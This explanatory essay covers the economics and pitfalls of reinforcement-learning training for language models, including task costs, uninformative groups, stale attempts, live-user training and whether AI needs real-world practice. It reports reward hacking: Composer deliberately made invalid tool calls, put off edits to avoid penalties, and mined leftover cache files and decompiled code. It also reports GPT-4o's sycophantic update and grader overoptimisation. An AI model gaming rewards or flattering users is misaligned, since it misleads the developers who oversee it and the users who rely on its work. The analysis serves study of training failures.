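Evaluations within a round can run in parallel, but the rounds must run one after another, because the model has to be updated with the results of one batch before it can make better attempts in the next. With one-week evaluations, 1,000 rounds take about 19 years regardless of the batch size. The developer could instead run 100 rounds of 10,000 attempts each, which would take under two years but update the model only 100 times. Running 10,000 evaluations at once is much easier with software than with chemistry experiments, which need equipment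 and materials. At $20 each, a million attempts cost $20 million however they are divided into rounds.

Rozanov and colleagues propose using expert knowledge to get more from each slow evaluation. They tested this on writing fast code for graphics processors, where feedback takes 2 to 30 minutes. Their method guides the model through the stages a programmer would follow: getting the code to compile, then to run, then to give correct results, and finally to run fast. The share of correct programs from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, rose from 21% to 33%.

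The improvement almost disappeared for models with extra training on code. The experiment also involved no training, and feedback was equally slow for both methods. It is therefore better evidence that expert guidance helps than that slow feedback will limit AI.

### What training tasks cost

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a training task at $200 to $2,000, so the $1,000 tasks in the invented benchmark are typical. Especially complex software tasks can cost $20,000. Many tasks also need an environment for the model to work in, such as a simulated website or office program. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a product like Slack. Exclusive use of a task or environment costs four to five times as much as shared use.

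Environments written by AI can be far cheaper. *The Training Grounds* (2026) cites an average cost of about $4. But a researcher at an AI lab told Barber and Denain that many website copies made with AI are too buggy to be useful.

A bad task also wastes computing, which can cost more than the task. If a model makes 64 attempts at one task in the invented benchmark, the attempts cost $1,280. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks, that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task. However, Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* appears to forecast a figure of that size for a year later, about five times what developers were spending when it was written. Mechanize also benefits if customers believe that cheap tasks cost them more in the end.

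The market for practice environments is growing quickly. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the training company micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on company data for these environments. Plato, a smaller competitor, pays professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations. This spending is still small next to the computing budgets of the largest developers. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026.

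### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight attempts in a GRPO group pass or all eight fail, every score equals the group's average and the model learns nothing. For a group of G attempts, the chance of this is:

**share of uninformative groups = p^G + (1 − p)^G**

The invented benchmark shows how much this can cost. Eight attempts at all 200 tasks cost $32,000.

| Pass rate on each task | Groups that teach nothing | Cost per useful group |
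|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | $2,070 |
| 10% | 43% | $281 |
| 50% | 1% | $161 |
| 90% | 43% | $281 |
| 99% | 92% | $2,070 |

A set of training tasks therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, much as a saturated benchmark stops separating models. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the size of the update is proportional to the group's standard deviation. The update is largest when four of the eight attempts pass. A single pass still produces an update about two thirds as large, so the model can learn a lot from a hard task once it solves it occasionally.

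Changing the prompt can be enough to fix a failing training run. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model answered 0.08% of school maths problems correctly under one prompt. In a run of 6,400 groups of eight answers, only about 40 groups would have taught the model anything. A prompt with three worked examples raised the pass rate to 18.3% and the share of useful groups to about 80%.

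Training can also push a model into this state. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) examined models that had first been trained for too long to imitate example answers. It calculated that, at the worst point, the model would learn nothing from 85% of groups.

Developers have several remedies, and *EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews some of them. DAPO discards uninformative groups and samples new ones until the batch is full, but generating the discarded attempts still uses compute. Another method gets a signal from the model's uncertainty about each token, even when all the scores are equal. Larger groups also help. At a pass rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success rises from 8% with eight attempts to 47% with 64.

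The usual remedy is to keep changing the tasks. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, and one suggested dropping tasks once their pass rate reaches about 70%. Cursor selects and creates harder tasks during training because Composer begins to solve most of the existing ones. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor.

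### Old attempts and old reward models

Attempts also go out of date, because each update changes the model that produced them. Early game-playing systems could learn from large stores of old games, but language models are much more sensitive to stale attempts, according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*. Even tiny numerical differences between the model that makes the attempts and the one that learns from them can make training unstable.

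In theory, developers can correct for this by weighting each old attempt by the new model's probability of producing it divided by the old model's. These weights can become extreme. If the new model is 0.1% more likely to choose each token, an attempt of 10,000 tokens gets a weight of 1.001^10,000, or about 22,000. In practice, developers limit the weights, which makes training more stable but the correction less accurate.

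Slow tasks make the problem worse. If the model changes every hour and an attempt takes a day, the result applies to a version that is 24 updates old.

The grader can go out of date too. For work that no program can check, developers often train a reward model on human judgements to predict which answers people will prefer. People made those judgements about an earlier model's answers. Suppose the longer ones were usually more thorough, so the reward model learned to give longer answers higher scores. If the main model later starts padding its answers, the reward model may keep giving it higher rewards. New human judgements would correct this, but at $5 per comparison, 5,000 would cost $25,000 each time.

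### Simulated tasks and live users

Most training for coding models takes place in simulated environments, which differ from ordinary use. The computer is easier to simulate than the person using it, but even the simulated computer can be unconvincing. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes detect when it is running in a fake environment.

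Cursor avoids some of these problems by also training on real use. It began with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company trains Tab on users' decisions to accept or reject its suggestions.

The company later extended the method to Composer, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. It converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, runs its own tests and releases the new version, as often as every five hours. Because the cycle is short, the attempts used for training come from a model close to the current one.

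Cursor compared versions by giving them to different users. With the newer version, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses were 10.3% faster. The post gives no margins of error. The first two measures also probably resemble the rewards, so an independent review would be stronger evidence that the code had improved.

Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to avoid a bad reward by deliberately making one on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The model later started asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

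Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users complain when their work isn't done. This protection works only if the reward reflects what users need.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, reinforced their anger and doubts, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

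The tests before release missed the problem. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. User approval is a poor test for sycophancy, because sycophancy makes users like a model more. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

Live feedback is probably more reliable for coding than for personal advice. A programmer usually finds out when code doesn't work, but someone who follows bad advice may never learn that a better answer was possible.

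### When the reward rises and the work gets worse

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that doesn't accomplish the task. Training can make a rare loophole common. Suppose that 1% of a model's attempts exploit a flaw in the checks and always pass, while honest attempts pass half the time. After each round, the developer trains the model to imitate only the attempts that passed. If the model's honest ability doesn't improve, the ratio of cheating to honest attempts doubles every round:

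| Rounds of training | Attempts that cheat | Measured pass rate | Attempts that solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 24% | 62% | 38% |
| 7 | 56% | 78% | 22% |
| 10 | 91% | 96% | 4% |

At the start, the flaw adds half a percentage point to the measured pass rate, far less than the standard error of a 200-task test. After ten rounds, the measured pass rate has almost doubled, but the model solves almost none of the tasks. Real training also makes the model better at solving tasks honestly and updates it less abruptly, so the change is usually slower.

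Learned rewards can fail in a similar way without an obvious loophole. In an early study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton let a large reward model stand in for people's true preferences and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model. The small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. When they generated several answers and kept the one the small model preferred, the true improvement was roughly:

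**true improvement = d(α − βd)**

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from the model's usual ones, α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. The improvement peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, beyond which the answers are worse than at the start. Larger reward models and more human judgements generally delay the decline.

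The same problem affects the AI graders that developers now use with checklists. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two graders on medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of judgements, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. The reward rose sharply in training with the weaker grader, but the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. The stronger grader reduced the problem, but throughout training it still credited some new points that the panel rejected.

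The type of grading error may matter more than its frequency. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) cites evidence that training may tolerate random errors, and that error rates don't predict how much damage systematic errors do. A model can learn to write whatever the grader consistently overrates, whereas random passes don't favor any strategy it could learn.

Better models also find more loopholes. For some synthetic tasks, Cursor removes a feature from a working program and asks Composer to rebuild it. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another, it translated compiled Java code back into readable form to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found these cases with AI monitoring tools.

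Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training task. One founder said that achieving this takes many rounds of revision. The company Plato checks both an agent's result and how the agent reached it, which the company says prevents agents from gaming the test.

Developers can also run a separate check that they don't use in training. In the invented benchmark, engineers could review 50 passing repairs after every hundred updates, at $5,000 per review. If the reward rises while the engineers accept fewer repairs, the developer should suspect the grader. But if the developer keeps adjusting training to improve the review results, the review gradually becomes another target, like a hidden test that a team uses repeatedly to choose models.

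### Whether AI needs practice in the real world

Some people expect AI systems to take over AI research and quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people in almost every field. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this can't happen inside a data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. He expects an isolated AI that improves itself against benchmarks to get better at benchmarks without becoming much more capable elsewhere.

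Reed starts from the observation that models become good at what they practise. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions of the work but no record of people doing it. He compares training on such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is an exception, because the text is itself the work. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no relevant examples.

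Reed also doubts that simulations can fill the gap. Researchers can't tell whether success in a simulation is real without access to the actual task, and he cites the finding that maintainers reject many fixes that pass automated tests. For some work, the data doesn't exist until someone acts. For example, nobody knows how customers will respond to a new product before a company offers it. He concludes that companies have to either deploy AI widely to get the data or recreate large parts of the economy themselves.

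Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if AI companies expected their models to learn on the job soon, they would have little reason to pay for training environments that teach the models to use Excel or a web browser. *The data black hole at the center of AI* attributes most of the recent progress to more and better data, and questions whether models have become much better at learning from few examples.

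Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* replies that automated researchers could invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. Companies could then gather the real-world data in a few months. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the same learning algorithm can master both games. Reed answers a similar objection by saying nobody can judge a learning algorithm without a varied set of real problems. That claim seems too strong, because developers can test an algorithm on simulated tasks it has never encountered. But moving from games with clear rules to jobs with slow and ambiguous feedback is still a large step.

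A reader commenting on Patel's essay argues instead that AI systems may keep needing a thousand times as much data as a person, but that tens of thousands of copies could collect it at once and share what they learn. The reader accepts that this wouldn't work for everything, since nobody can send 1,000 copies to fight 1,000 separate wars.

Both replies accept that AI needs some real-world data, so they disagree with Reed mainly about how much it needs and how long collecting it will take. To show that wide deployment is unnecessary, critics would need evidence that skills transfer from tasks developers can simulate or check.

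The evidence on transfer is mixed. The Oxford essay points out that earlier game-playing systems became superhuman at one game without getting better at others, and says that training on rewards will probably make language models similarly narrow. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that maths tasks transfer less well to other abilities. But the rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions, suggests that models can learn to handle unfamiliar situations, although developers may have trained them on similar games.

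Mathematics gives the best evidence of how far AI can go without deployment. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This problem, about which calculations computers can do efficiently, had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions that a computer program can check. With such a program, a developer can give a model as much practice as it can pay for, without customers or outside data. The proofs don't refute Reed, because his exception for work that consists of text can cover mathematics as well as code, but they show that the exception includes some of the hardest intellectual work there is.

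Results in other fields are weaker. In Shaked and Nagisetty's tests on long biology projects, the best model scored 0.57 out of 1, or 0.67 with feedback and retries. The most common failure was submitting far too many or too few results, such as a list of genes that was much too long. The models Epoch AI tested on its own work also fell short.

This pattern fits Reed's view that models improve at what they can practise, but it is weaker evidence that they need deployment. Programs graded the biology projects, so developers could train models on similar projects without customers. The slowest agent took an average of 3.6 hours per project. Even if every attempt in a batch ran in parallel, 1,000 training rounds at that speed would take 150 days.

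Reed's argument seems strongest for work such as negotiation or running a company, where success depends on how other people react. It is weaker for science and office work, because developers can buy expert judgements and build realistic tasks, as many already do. If models had to practise in the real world, how much this slowed progress would depend largely on how many examples they needed. If a job's outcome takes a month to become clear, 1,000 copies of a model doing that job could collect 10,000 results in ten months, but would need about 83 years to collect a million.
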